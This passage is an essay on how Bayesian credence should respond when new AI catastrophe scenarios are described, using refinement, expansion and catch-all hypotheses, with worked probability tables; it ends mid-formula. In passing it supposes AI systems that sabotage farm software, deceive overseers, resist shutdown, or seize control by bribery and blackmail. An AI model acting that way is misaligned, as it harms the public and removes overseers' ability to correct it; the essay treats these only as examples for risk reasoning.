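# Do newly described AI catastrophe scenarios add risk or divide up existing credence?

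## The question, and a worked example to carry through

"P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People base these estimates partly on scenarios, which describe how AI could lead to catastrophe, such as through an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes its operators' control. Writers keep describing new scenarios. Someone who already has an estimate must then decide whether a new scenario should raise it, or whether the estimate already allowed for disasters nobody had thought of yet.

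The economist Noah Smith faced this question in early 2026. In 2023 he had listed the ways the human race could die within a short time: nuclear war, bioweapons, other mass-destruction events such as an asteroid strike, mass suicide, extermination by robots, and major environmental catastrophe. His *Updated thoughts on AI risk* added starvation, which he had missed. Almost all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write that software before long. An AI that sabotaged or wiped it could stop the harvesters, and people would begin to starve within weeks. Smith thought he should have seen this in 2023, since E. M. Forster published a story with much the same plot in 1909. He still ranked it below his other worries, because people could probably use a rival AI to fix the machines.

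Smith thinks a seventh item on the list should raise the estimate. In an interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, he said that hearing of a way for AI to kill humans that he hadn't considered would raise his figure, because "that's how additive probability works". His figure for extinction or the collapse of civilisation had just risen about tenfold, to roughly 10%, but starvation contributed little to the rise. His main fear was an engineered virus, and bioweapons had been on the list since 2023. He changed his mind after seeing what AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could now do, which is new evidence about an old item. The farm software is closer to the case in question, because the idea had been in print for a century and Smith had not considered it.

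### Credence, additivity and the state space

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. On the standard theory, known as Bayesianism, a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. One of those axioms is additivity. If A and B cannot both be true, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the set-up with someone guessing which film the local cinema will show tonight. The person considers four possibilities: a French thriller, a French comedy, a German thriller and a German comedy. A set of mutually exclusive possibilities like this, over which a person spreads credence, is called a state space, and the credences must sum to 100%. Then it occurs to the person that the film might be a drama.

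AI scenarios are harder to separate than films, because several could happen together. A hostile AI might release a virus and also shut down the farms, and adding the two probabilities would count that future twice. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) shows one way to avoid this. It covers omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, which is narrower than catastrophe. It sorts every AI-driven omnicide under five headings, according to whether the killing was intended by nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. A case that fits two headings goes under the earlier one. Smith's starvation scenario would go under the first heading if the software simply failed, and under the last if an AI sabotaged it.

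The five headings are exhaustive, so any newly described omnicide falls under one of them. The estimate may still change, because a person who reads about the farm software may decide that its heading deserves more credence than before.

Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone considers a possibility for the first time. The new possibility may subdivide one the person already recognized, which is called refinement, or fall outside all of them, which is called expansion. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) describes a person's state of mind as the set of propositions the person is aware of and the confidence the person has in each. Learning evidence changes the confidence, while awareness growth adds propositions to the set.

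Bayesians have an exact rule for responding to evidence, called conditionalisation, which sets each new credence equal to the old credence conditional on what one has learned. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, gives the example of a friend, Jan, whose politics you are trying to guess. You have credence 3/12 that Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that she is a centrist and 7/12 that she is a conservative. If you learn that she isn't a conservative, the rule gives 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. Now suppose you learn nothing about Jan, but acquire the concept "leftist" and realise she might be one. Traditional Bayesianism is "silent", as Steele and Stefánsson put it, on what your four credences should now be. Pettigrew tests the main arguments for conditionalisation on cases like this one and concludes that reason constrains our response to awareness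 growth much less tightly than our response to evidence.

### What a P(doom) figure leaves open

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The post set off a wide debate in the press. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" to cover people using AI to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. Nobody can tell from a bare 10% how a person divides it among these routes, or how much of it they reserve for routes nobody has described. One person may have reached 10% by adding up three familiar dangers, while another may have assigned half of it to unknown ones. The same new scenario could reasonably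 raise the first person's estimate and leave the second's unchanged.

People also define the outcome differently. Some mean literal extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A common wording is extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be similarly bad. The same question applies to any definition that includes permanent loss of control alongside extinction.

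An estimate also depends on its deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, borrows forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's test that a forecast needs an objective measure and a date. He cites a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI killing about a billion people, a lower bar than extinction. They put it below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, so changing only the date raises the upper bound tenfold. Writers can easily change the date when they repeat an estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and a few lines later gives it as "by 2030", which cuts a ten-year window to about four years.

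Finally, some people state the figure on the assumption that a certain kind of AI arrives. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists several meanings of the expression, including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One reader replied by proposing to split the number into P(AGI) and P(doom given AGI). Suppose someone thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, that it would bring catastrophe with probability 20%, and that nothing short of it could. Their overall credence is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, but they could honestly answer either "20%" or "16%" when asked for their p(doom). Another reader objected that quoting such a number treats the risk as fixed, whatever people do about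 it.

### Four cells and a new scenario

Take a person who has pinned all this down. Their total, meaning their overall credence that AI causes a catastrophe by any route, covers the period to 2100 and assumes nothing about whether AGI arrives. They have read every scenario in circulation, and they also know that the future may hold things nobody has described. They divide their credence like this:

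| | By a course of events someone has described (named) | By a course of events nobody has described (unnamed) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 4% | **16%** |
| Survival | 78% | 6% | 84% |
| Sum | 90% | 10% | 100% |

The total is 16%. The 10% at the bottom of the "unnamed" column is the person's credence in the general catch-all, the proposition that none of the possibilities they have thought of is true. Unnamed catastrophe is the catastrophic part of that catch-all, with a credence of 4%. No real estimate is this exact. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reported. The example uses whole numbers so that readers can follow how credence moves.

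Now someone publishes a new scenario. The person thinks it over and gives it 3%, counting only futures in which this route, rather than an older one, brings the catastrophe. All the credences must still sum to 100%, so the 3 points have to come from somewhere:

| Cell that gives up the 3 points | New scenario | Older named catastrophe | Unnamed catastrophe | Named survival | Unnamed survival | New total |
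|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed catastrophe | 3% | 12% | 1% | 78% | 6% | **16%** |
| Named catastrophe | 3% | 9% | 4% | 78% | 6% | **16%** |
| Unnamed catastrophe (1 point) and named survival (2 points) | 3% | 12% | 3% | 76% | 6% | **18%** |
| Named survival | 3% | 12% | 4% | 75% | 6% | **19%** |
| Unnamed survival | 3% | 12% | 4% | 78% | 3% | **19%** |

Every row is coherent, meaning that its credences obey the probability axioms. If the two old catastrophe cells together lose *c* points, the new total is 16 + 3 − *c*. Coherence places almost no limit on *c*, so with the new scenario fixed at 3%, a coherent person could end up with any total from 3% to 100%.

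Which row applies depends on what the person used to believe. Suppose the new scenario is Smith's failing farm software. Someone who had long expected somebody to think of a disaster roughly like this will take the points from unnamed catastrophe. Someone who had expected a hostile AI to kill people with a virus, and now thinks it might cut off their food instead, will move points from one named route to another. A third person had pictured a future in which AI writes all the farm software and everyone eats well, and had counted it as survival. This person now sees that some of those futures end in famine, and takes the points from survival.

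The total can also fall. While working through the farm scenario, the person might notice a defence, such as keeping essential machinery under controls that no AI can alter. The same defence might block several older routes to catastrophe. Suppose that older named catastrophe then drops from 12% to 8% and unnamed catastrophe from 4% to 3%, while the new scenario keeps its 3%. Then *c* is 5 and the total is 14%. Smith told Shapira that more thought or information could lower his own estimate, for instance if deadly viruses turned out to be very hard to engineer or AI agents very hard to jailbreak (to trick out of their safeguards). He is even reassured when agents misbehave in small ways, because society then gets a warning before a large incident.

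### "Already priced in" and "one more way to fail"

People who meet a new scenario tend to give one of two opposed answers. One is that the old estimate already included it. The person in the example never assumed that the list of routes was complete, and so assigned 4 points to unnamed catastrophe. The new scenario accounts for part of those 4 points, and the total stays at 16%. This answer fits the orthodox form of Bayesianism that de Canson defends, in which the space of possibilities never changes size. A possibility that someone considers for the first time must therefore have been part of a catch-all from the start, and awareness growth only improves the person's ability to tell possibilities apart.

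Pettigrew examines a rule, which he calls Conservatism, that would make the answer compulsory. It requires you to keep your old credence in every proposition that had one, so "AI causes a catastrophe" stays at the 16% it had before the new scenario arrived. One argument for the rule is that you should judge possible new credences by how good the resulting decisions look from the standpoint of your old credences, extended to cover the new propositions. Since becoming aware of a new possibility rules nothing out, the old credences always come out best. Pettigrew replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is over whether someone whose view of the possibilities has just changed should still judge from the old standpoint. He considers the rule implausibly strict.

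Smith gives the opposing answer, that a new scenario is one more way to fail and more ways to fail mean more risk. This describes rather well how many people reach their estimates, by adding up the dangers they know of. Smith's 2023 list had no entry for dangers he had missed. Someone whose estimate is the sum of such a list has in effect treated every undescribed future as survival, so the 3 points can come only from survival, unless some older danger now looks less likely. But additivity alone does not establish Smith's conclusion, because it applies to the sum of a person's credences at one time and does not determine how today's sum should compare with yesterday's.

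Neither answer works if a person applies it to every new scenario. In the example, taking the first new scenario's probability out of unnamed catastrophe leaves 1 point there, which is too little for a second scenario at 3%. Adding 3 points from survival each time would bring the total probability of catastrophe to 100% after 28 scenarios, and writers can surely think of that many.

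## Refinement and expansion of the state space

How a new scenario should change a person's credences depends partly on whether it refines or expands the possibilities they already had in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether expansion ever happens, and so about what it means to "add" a danger to an estimate.

### Dividing an old possibility, or going beyond the list

Pettigrew gives a simple case of refinement. You sort people's politics into left and right, and you have credence 4/5 that your friend Jan is on the left and 1/5 that she is on the right. Then you learn that people also differ on a social axis, from authoritarian to libertarian. Your two possibilities become four: left-libertarian, left-authoritarian, right-libertarian and right-authoritarian. Each new possibility falls entirely within one of the old ones. The "leftist" case is an expansion, because Pettigrew does not treat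 being a leftist as a way of being liberal, centrist or conservative.

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish refinement from expansion by counting. They describe each possibility by the basic propositions that are true in it, where a basic proposition states a simple fact without any "and", "or" or "not". When the number of possibilities rises, awareness grows by refinement if at least some of them get longer, and by expansion if none does. The person guessing tonight's film starts with four possibilities, each two propositions long, such as "French and thriller". If this person realises that the dialogue might be in difficult or easy language, there are now eight possibilities, each three propositions long, so awareness has grown by refinement. If the person realises instead that the film might be a drama, there are six possibilities, each still two propositions long, so awareness has grown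 by expansion.

Refinement and expansion can happen at once. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat and has considered only whether the rent will go up. The tenant might then realise both that the landlord could sell the rented flat, which is an expansion, and that interest rates could rise, which is a refinement.

The same book gives an example, based on an episode in Australia in the 1920s, of a realisation that could be either refinement or expansion. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, a non-native cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep uprooting the plants by hand. She considers two states of the world: the moth eats the cactus if she releases it, or it doesn't. Then she sees a moth land on a native plant, and realises that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself.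 Each of her two states now divides into one where the moth becomes a pest and one where it doesn't, so this is a refinement. But Steele and Stefánsson add in a footnote that she might have assumed the moth would do no harm. In that case, both of her original states already ruled out the moth becoming a pest, so the new possibility lies outside them and her awareness has grown by expansion.

Someone who reads about failing farm software is in much the same position. If one of their old possibilities was "AI writes the farm software", with no assumption about the outcome, the famine scenario divides it. If the possibility was "AI writes the farm software and everyone eats", the famine scenario lies outside it. Few people could say afterwards which of the two they had in mind.

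### Unconsidered and inconceivable

The conservationist knew what moths and pests were but had not thought of the two together while making this decision. Steele and Stefánsson still count this as limited awareness. They define a person as aware of a possibility in a given decision if she could take it into account at that moment, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. A person can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she lacks the concepts or because she is merely absent-minded.

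They reserve the term "radically unfamiliar" for possibilities that a person has no concepts for. Early industrialists could not have weighed the effect of their factories on the global climate, because the science they knew did not include a greenhouse effect on that scale. Most published AI scenarios are unfamiliar only in the ordinary sense that readers have not yet connected things they already know about, such as software, harvests and hunger.

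A person may have had an attitude to a possibility they never considered. If somebody had asked Smith in 2023 whether a software failure could starve a country, he could probably have answered at once. Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that a theory of awareness growth has to take such dispositions into account. A radically unfamiliar possibility is different, because the person would not have understood the question.

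### Three kinds of growth

de Canson sorts the cases more finely, using the example of a person who has been given a book and hasn't unwrapped it yet. The person wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. Their awareness could grow in three ways:

- **Internal growth:** if the book is poetry, it might be prose poems or verse. The new possibilities divide a single old one.
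- **Orthogonal growth:** the book might be a paperback or a hardback. The new possibilities are logically independent of the old ones, so they cut across the whole list.
- **Lateral growth:** the book might be a collection of short stories. The new possibility is incompatible with everything the person was considering.

AI scenarios come in all three kinds. In an example of internal growth, someone has "AI takeover" on their list and has always pictured an AI that seizes weapons. They then realise that an AI might instead bribe and blackmail officials until it controls the government. Both are ways for the old entry to come true. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, the third post in a series, recommends this kind of division to evaluate a broad hypothesis. Its example is a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable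 than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. One can evaluate this hypothesis through a range of more specific scenarios, though even these remain coarse.

For orthogonal growth, suppose it occurs to someone that the most capable AI systems might run in a few guarded data centres, or might run on millions of ordinary computers. Humanity could survive or suffer a catastrophe either way, so the new variable divides every cell in the worked example. The person there had a total of 16%. They might now give each arrangement a credence of 50%, and put the chance of catastrophe at 10% with a few data centres and 22% with millions of computers. Then the total is still

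0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 22% = 16%.

But the new estimates may not combine to give the old figure. Someone who considers the two arrangements separately for the first time might put the probability of catastrophe at 12% under one and 28% under the other, which gives 20% overall if the arrangements are equally likely. "Orthogonal" means only that the choice of arrangement is logically independent of whether catastrophe occurs, so one arrangement may still make catastrophe much more likely than the other.

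As an example of lateral growth, suppose a person has considered three futures: AI systems rebel and seize power, people use AI to kill on a vast scale, or people keep AI under control. The person then realizes that people might hand over one decision after another to AI until they could no longer take any of them back, even if no AI ever rebelled and nobody misused one. None of the three original possibilities is true in that future.

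Whether a new possibility counts as a refinement or an expansion depends on how the original possibilities were listed. Mahtani shows this with a guest who is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks the singer is either the landlord or Bob. As far as the guest is aware, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" are equivalent. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. This refines the list "landlord, tenant", because the second tenant singing is one way for a tenant to be singing, but it expands the list "landlord, Bob", because the second tenant is neither of them.

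A person with a P(doom) estimate often has two such lists as well. One contains only "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe". These exhaust the possibilities, so any new route to catastrophe refines this list. The other contains the particular scenarios the person has heard of, and a new route may well fall outside it. If someone has treated the two lists as equivalent, their credence in catastrophe was just their credence that one of the known scenarios would happen. Like the guest who took "a tenant" to mean Bob, they have to distinguish the two when they learn of a new scenario.

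Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from Mahtani's cases that awareness growth has two stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities they are aware of and then extends their beliefs to the new set. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second. For the guest, that means settling how "tenant", "Bob" and "the other tenant" are related before asking what credence each should get.

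### De Canson's argument that the state space never grows

De Canson argues that all awareness growth is refinement, even in the case of the short stories. The argument rests on what de Canson calls orthodox Bayesianism, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A rational person's credences are probabilities. The propositions they cover must therefore form a Boolean algebra, which means that anyone who entertains a proposition also entertains its negation, and anyone who entertains two propositions also entertains "both" and "at least one". The algebra also contains a trivial proposition, written Ω and known as the sample space, which always has credence 1.
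2. Ω is the necessary proposition, the one that could not have been false.
3. What is necessary doesn't change when somebody has a new idea, so Ω can't grow.
4. "The book is a novel or a collection of poems" is not necessary. By the first premise, anyone who entertains it also entertains its negation, "the book is something else".
5. Short stories fall under "something else". When the person thinks of them, that proposition divides into "short stories" and "something else still", while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were.

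"Something else" is a catch-all, and earlier writers had mostly treated catch-alls as a way to make room for later discoveries. On de Canson's account, the fourth premise requires one whether or not the person ever discovers anything. Catch-alls are also commonplace. Someone who wonders whether it will rain also entertains "it won't rain", and could just as well call that possibility "dry". A Boolean algebra represents only the logical relations between propositions, so it doesn't distinguish catch-alls from other propositions. De Canson concludes that the theory can't distinguish internal from lateral growth, even though the distinction looks natural at first.

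The argument is weakest for a person who is convinced that every book is either a novel or a collection of poems. This person assigns no credence to "something else", not even zero, because they don't consider it at all. De Canson accepts that they are irrational by orthodox Bayesian standards, since they have mistaken a contingent proposition for a necessary one. But orthodox Bayesianism requires people to recognise every necessary truth, and real people don't. De Canson treats the case as part of this general problem, known as logical omniscience, and so sees no special difficulty about awareness growth. Still, it is easy to imagine someone in discussions of AI who sincerely believes that a machine must either obey its makers or rebel against them, and who has never wondered whether it could do anything else.

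### State spaces relative to awareness

The opposing view gives up the second premise. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whom de Canson quotes, calls for "only a slight tweak" to standard Bayesianism. The tweak makes a person's attitudes relative to the possibilities they are aware of. His model has two sets of possibilities. The larger set contains every possibility, or at least every one the modeller can think of. The smaller set contains those that the person being modelled is aware of, and they have credences only in those.

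Steele and Stefánsson don't use the larger layer. They build the state space from the basic propositions a person is aware of, so the person gets a new space when that set grows. The trivial proposition covers everything the person currently regards as possible. It still has credence 1 after the person thinks of dramas, but it now covers six kinds of film instead of four.

Their main objection to a universal catch-all is that a person could not define it. "Everything else" means the set of all possibilities minus the person's own list, and it is hard to see how anyone could grasp that set if some of its members are beyond what they can put into words. They admit that this objection could prove too much, since people have credences in many abstract propositions that they can't spell out. They also accept that a thoughtful person may set aside a proposition for whatever they might have missed.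 But they reject a model that gives everyone such a proposition automatically, because they want to be able to describe a person who has no idea that anything is missing and then ask what rationality requires of that person. A further dispute, over whether anyone can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all, underlies this one.

On de Canson's view, nobody literally adds a possibility. A person who adds "famine from failed farm software" to a list of dangers has only named part of something that was already in the state space. On the other view, a person can come closer to literally adding a possibility. In the film example, all of the person's credence was divided among four kinds of film. Two of the six new possibilities, the French drama and the German drama, were not among those four, so any credence in a drama has to come from them.

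Even then, "adding" is a loose description. Steele and Stefánsson define a possibility as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every basic proposition the person is aware of. Once "drama" is added, every possibility must also assign it a truth value, so the old and new spaces have no members in common. "French and thriller" seems to be in both only because we still describe it by the propositions that are true in it.

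The total credence in catastrophe can change even if every new scenario is a refinement. De Canson's view keeps the old propositions in place, but it does not require a person to keep their old credences in them. In the worked example, the person's four original cells covered every possible future, so all five ways of finding 3 points for the new scenario were refinements, yet they led to totals between 16% and 19%. Conversely, an expansion can leave the total unchanged, because the credence for a new catastrophe can come out of the older ones.

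For many people, the two views differ little in practice. Anyone who has asked whether their list of dangers is complete has considered the possibility of "something else", and both views can include a proposition for that possibility when representing the person's beliefs. The views differ over people who have never asked. Steele and Stefánsson describe such a person's state of mind more faithfully, while de Canson identifies a mistake in it.

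### New ideas and harder thinking

Credence can also change without any new possibility, when someone thinks harder about one they already knew. This is a logical update. For example, someone who first meets the idea that we are living in a computer simulation has grown in awareness. Someone who has known the idea for years but thought it far-fetched makes a logical update if they work through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument and see that assumptions they accept imply a high credence in the simulation idea.

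Refinement and expansion often occur together. A person might have thought of simulations only as video games, and then realise that a civilisation could run them to study its own past. This idea refines the hypothesis that we are in a simulation by dividing it by the simulation's purpose. It also adds a motive for running simulations that the person had not considered, so they may now think we are more likely to be in one.

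Reading a paper about an AI scenario usually has both effects. Suppose the person in the worked example reads about the farm software. They had never thought of this scenario but had expected somebody to describe a disaster of roughly this kind, so they give it 1 point from unnamed catastrophe, and the total stays at 16%. They also already believed that AI would write the software for most farm machinery, and that a fault in widely used software can stop every machine that runs it at once, but they had never put the two beliefs together. When they do, they raise the famine scenario to 3%, taking the other 2 points from named survival, and the total rises to 18%. The paper may also report facts that are new to them, such as how much farm machinery already depends on software. These facts are ordinary evidence and can change the total again.

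Separating the steps like this helps a person see where a rise in credence came from, but the separation can be overstated. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a filmgoer who has long known that the owner of the cinema is simple-minded. On realizing that films differ in how difficult their language is, the filmgoer concludes that tonight's film probably uses easy language. Because they associate easy language with thrillers, they also become more confident that it is a thriller rather than a comedy. The filmgoer knew about the owner all along but could not make this inference before thinking of language difficulty, so Steele and Stefánsson deny that the filmgoer has merely corrected some sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson also deny that the filmgoer first becomes more aware and then separately learns something, because nothing further happens to the filmgoer that could explain the second step.

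The same is true of the famine example. The reader's beliefs about farm software didn't affect their estimate until they thought of machinery failing everywhere at once. The extra 2 points depended on both the new idea and the reasoning, so the example doesn't show that new ideas alone leave the total unchanged.

### A test for new scenarios

A reader can find out how a scenario relates to their old list by asking one question: could the new scenario have been true while every possibility on the old list was false? If N is the new scenario and L₁ to Lₙ are the old possibilities, the question is whether

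N and not (L₁ or L₂ or … or Lₙ)

is consistent. The list should include the futures the reader counted as survival, as well as the dangers. If the answer is no, the scenario falls within possibilities the reader already had, and the next step is to find out which ones it divides. If the answer is yes, the old list was not exhaustive.

Smith's 2023 list has six dangers, to which we can add a seventh entry, "none of these things happens, and humanity survives." If farm software fails by accident and everyone starves, none of the six dangers has happened and humanity has not survived, so all seven entries are false and the scenario is outside the list. If an AI sabotages the software on purpose, it is less clear whether the scenario is outside the list, because Smith might have meant "extermination by robots" broadly enough to include it. Critch and Tsimerman's five headings are exhaustive,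 so they cover both scenarios.

A scenario that could occur without anything on the old list isn't always entirely new, so a second question is whether it could also occur together with something on the list. The wrapped book could be a paperback without being a novel or a collection of poems, but it could also be a paperback novel. Farm machinery could fail and cause a famine while a virus is killing everyone, but the reader has already counted that catastrophe. Only the futures in which the famine comes without any of the older dangers were missing from the list.

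If a list of possibilities ends with "or something else", no new scenario can fall outside it, so the reader learns very little by checking whether one does. It is better to check twice, once with that entry and once without it. If a scenario is covered only by "something else", its credence must come from whatever credence the reader had given that entry.

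## The catch-all: when undescribed catastrophes are already counted

Anyone who ends a list of possibilities with "something else" has to decide how much credence that entry deserves. Statisticians debated this in a discussion published in 1962, part of which is reprinted in Mayo's *G.A. Barnard* (2014). George Barnard objected that the probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set is complete, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He thought its probability might be vague but was usually "definitely very small".

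Savage's example shows how easily a list can leave something out. Asking for the melting point of the metal californium treats a list of temperatures as complete, but californium might have no melting point. It might turn straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually as glass does.

Barnard was not satisfied, because learning from evidence requires knowing how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. He asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley replied that he would give all the unlisted hypotheses together a probability of ε, the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity, and state his other probabilities on the condition that nothing new turned up. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter had "an emotional significance". Two people who had considered different alternatives might both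 arrive at a probability of one third, but their figures would not be comparable. Egon Pearson suggested that statisticians know at the start that their answers depend on the list of hypotheses, but forget this by the time they reach an answer.

The same thing can happen with P(doom). Someone who adds up the dangers they know of and gets 12% may mean "12%, if I have thought of everything", but leave out the condition when they repeat the number.

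### Attempts to put a number on "something else"

The philosopher Abner Shimony brought the catch-all into the philosophy of science in 1970. He wanted scientists to stay open to new theories. Conditionalisation can never raise a credence of zero, so a theory that starts with no credence will never gain any, however well it predicts the evidence. In *Vindication*, a later reply to a critic, Shimony calls his central rule the "tempering condition", under which a seriously proposed hypothesis should get enough credence at the start to have a chance of being accepted. He admitted that "seriously proposed" was vague. His rough criterion was that someone had made the proposal in circumstances that had favoured good guesses in the past, and he preferred to apply it broadly. A reader who follows Shimony will give a carefully worked-out AI scenario some credence, but the rule doesn't specify how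 much.

Shimony gave no number to the catch-all itself. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, explained in 1990 why he thought nobody could. The catch-all includes every theory that scientists have yet to discover, so working out how well it predicts the evidence would mean guessing the future history of science. Salmon's way round the problem was to compare two named theories at a time. If T₁ and T₂ are the theories and E is the evidence, then

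P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)].

The catch-all appears nowhere in this equation, so nobody has to put a number on it.

An example in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows that such a comparison can miss the possibility that all the hypotheses being compared are false. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come out positive. If she began with equal credence in the two hypotheses, the careless kitchen is now 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as probable as the careful one. But even a careless kitchen would infect all five dishes only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips were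 contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. The ratio of 3.2 million is correct even if both of her original hypotheses are false.

P(doom) estimates have the same difficulty. A person who compares named routes to catastrophe might conclude that an engineered pandemic is twice as likely as an AI takeover. They can't calculate the total probability of catastrophe from that ratio, because the total depends on how much credence lies outside the routes they compared.

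John Earman considered a more direct method in 1992. The catch-all starts with a fixed credence, and each new theory gets its credence by "shaving off" a piece of it, while the older theories keep what they had. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a doctor might do this. The doctor's list of possible causes for a patient's symptoms includes "some unknown disease". When the doctor hears of a newly discovered disease, it gets its own entry, and "some unknown disease" now covers only the diseases that are still unknown.

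Earman had two complaints about this method. One was that later theories get less and less credence. Suppose that each new AI scenario takes half of what remains in the worked example's unnamed catastrophe, which starts with 4 points. The first scenario gets 2 points, the second gets 1, and the fifth gets an eighth of a point, even if it is the most plausible. His other complaint was that shaving off never reduces the credence of older theories, although scientific revolutions do. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) recounts Earman's example of Einstein's special theory of relativity, which took credence away from the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham.

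Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid both complaints by leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified. They multiply the credences of the named hypotheses by one minus this unknown probability, so that the total is still one. Because the catch-all's probability has no definite value, it can't run low. But the named hypotheses no longer have definite probabilities either, only definite ratios to one another.

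That is a serious drawback for someone who wants a P(doom) figure. The person in the worked example had 90 points on named courses of events, including 12 on catastrophic ones. If they refuse to put a number on the catch-all, they can still say that, if events follow a course somebody has described, the chance of catastrophe is 12/90, or about 13%. But their total probability of catastrophe could be anything between 0% and 100%. If they set the catch-all at 10% but refuse to say how much of it is catastrophic, the total lies between 12% and 22%.

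### What one can know about an unstated possibility

The case against giving the catch-all a number is that nobody can state its content. Romanovskiy compares it to a container of names. We don't know how big the container is or how many names are in it. If we knew how many, we still wouldn't know the names, and if we knew the names, we wouldn't know what they stood for. Scientists judge a new theory partly by its simplicity and scope, which they can't do for a theory they have never seen.

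De Canson replies that a person can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to state its content. If the friend who gave the wrapped book loves experimental literature, the recipient may be fairly confident that it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, without any idea what else it could be. Henri Poincaré described a similar line of thought about science. Scientific theories have repeatedly come into fashion and then collapsed, so a physicist who knows this history may expect the current ones to collapse too. The physicist then has a reason to give the catch-all a high credence that doesn't depend on the content of the next theory.

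De Canson adds that catch-alls aren't the only propositions whose content people can't state. Suppose a physicist tells a layperson that the fundamental theory may be supersymmetry, quantum gravity, or something else. The layperson understands the two named theories no better than "something else". Named propositions also aren't always easier to judge. If the friend talks about experimental books all the time and has never mentioned novels, it may be easier to judge the probability of "something else" than that of a novel.

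These examples show that a catch-all can sometimes have a principled probability, but not that it always does. Romanovskiy's cases illustrate the difference. Liudmila expects her partner to take her somewhere surprising for dinner because it is their anniversary, so she has good reason to bet on a restaurant she hasn't thought of. On an ordinary evening, she might have no idea whether to expect a surprise, and might refuse to bet at any odds. Historians disagree about whether syphilis was native to Europe or came from the Americas. They can infer very little from the collapse of past physical theories about whether the true answer is one that nobody has proposed. Whether a catch-all can have a sensible probability depends on whether there is relevant indirect evidence, such as the anniversary.

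There is indirect evidence for giving some credence to undescribed AI catastrophes. People have often failed to foresee what a new technology would do, which is a reason to give a fair amount of credence to futures that nobody has described. There is also reason to think that some of those futures are catastrophic. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, remarks that in a contest between two players, one who is much more intelligent may have strategies the other isn't aware of. If people face a hostile AI far more capable than they are, the way it defeats them may well be one they haven't described. But a person could accept both points and give undescribed catastrophes a probability of 1% or 20%.

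The dispute is also partly about what the catch-all covers. Steele and Stefánsson object only to an objective catch-all, which covers every way the world might be that a person has failed to consider. They accept a subjective one, which covers whatever the person suspects they have left out, and which is the kind the person in the worked example has. If someone doesn't suspect they have left anything out, an observer could still add an objective catch-all with zero credence, but Steele and Stefánsson see no use in this because it would describe how the person looks to somebody wiser.

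### The general catch-all and unnamed catastrophe

In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor can split new diseases off from "some unknown disease" without changing the probability that the patient is ill. Everything in that category is a disease, so naming one moves credence from one illness to another. The same is true of AI scenarios only if the catch-all is limited to undescribed catastrophes, because a general catch-all also includes undescribed futures in which humanity survives.

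Let N be a person's credence in named catastrophe, and let *c* now stand for their credence in the general catch-all. Let *q* be the share of the catch-all that is catastrophic. Unnamed catastrophe then has a credence of *qc*, and the total is

N + *qc*.

Now someone describes a new route to catastrophe. The person gives it a credence of *w*, takes all of this out of the general catch-all, and leaves the older named possibilities alone. The catch-all shrinks to *c* − *w*. Its catastrophic share may have changed too, so call the new share *q′*. The new total is

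N + *w* + *q′*(*c* − *w*).

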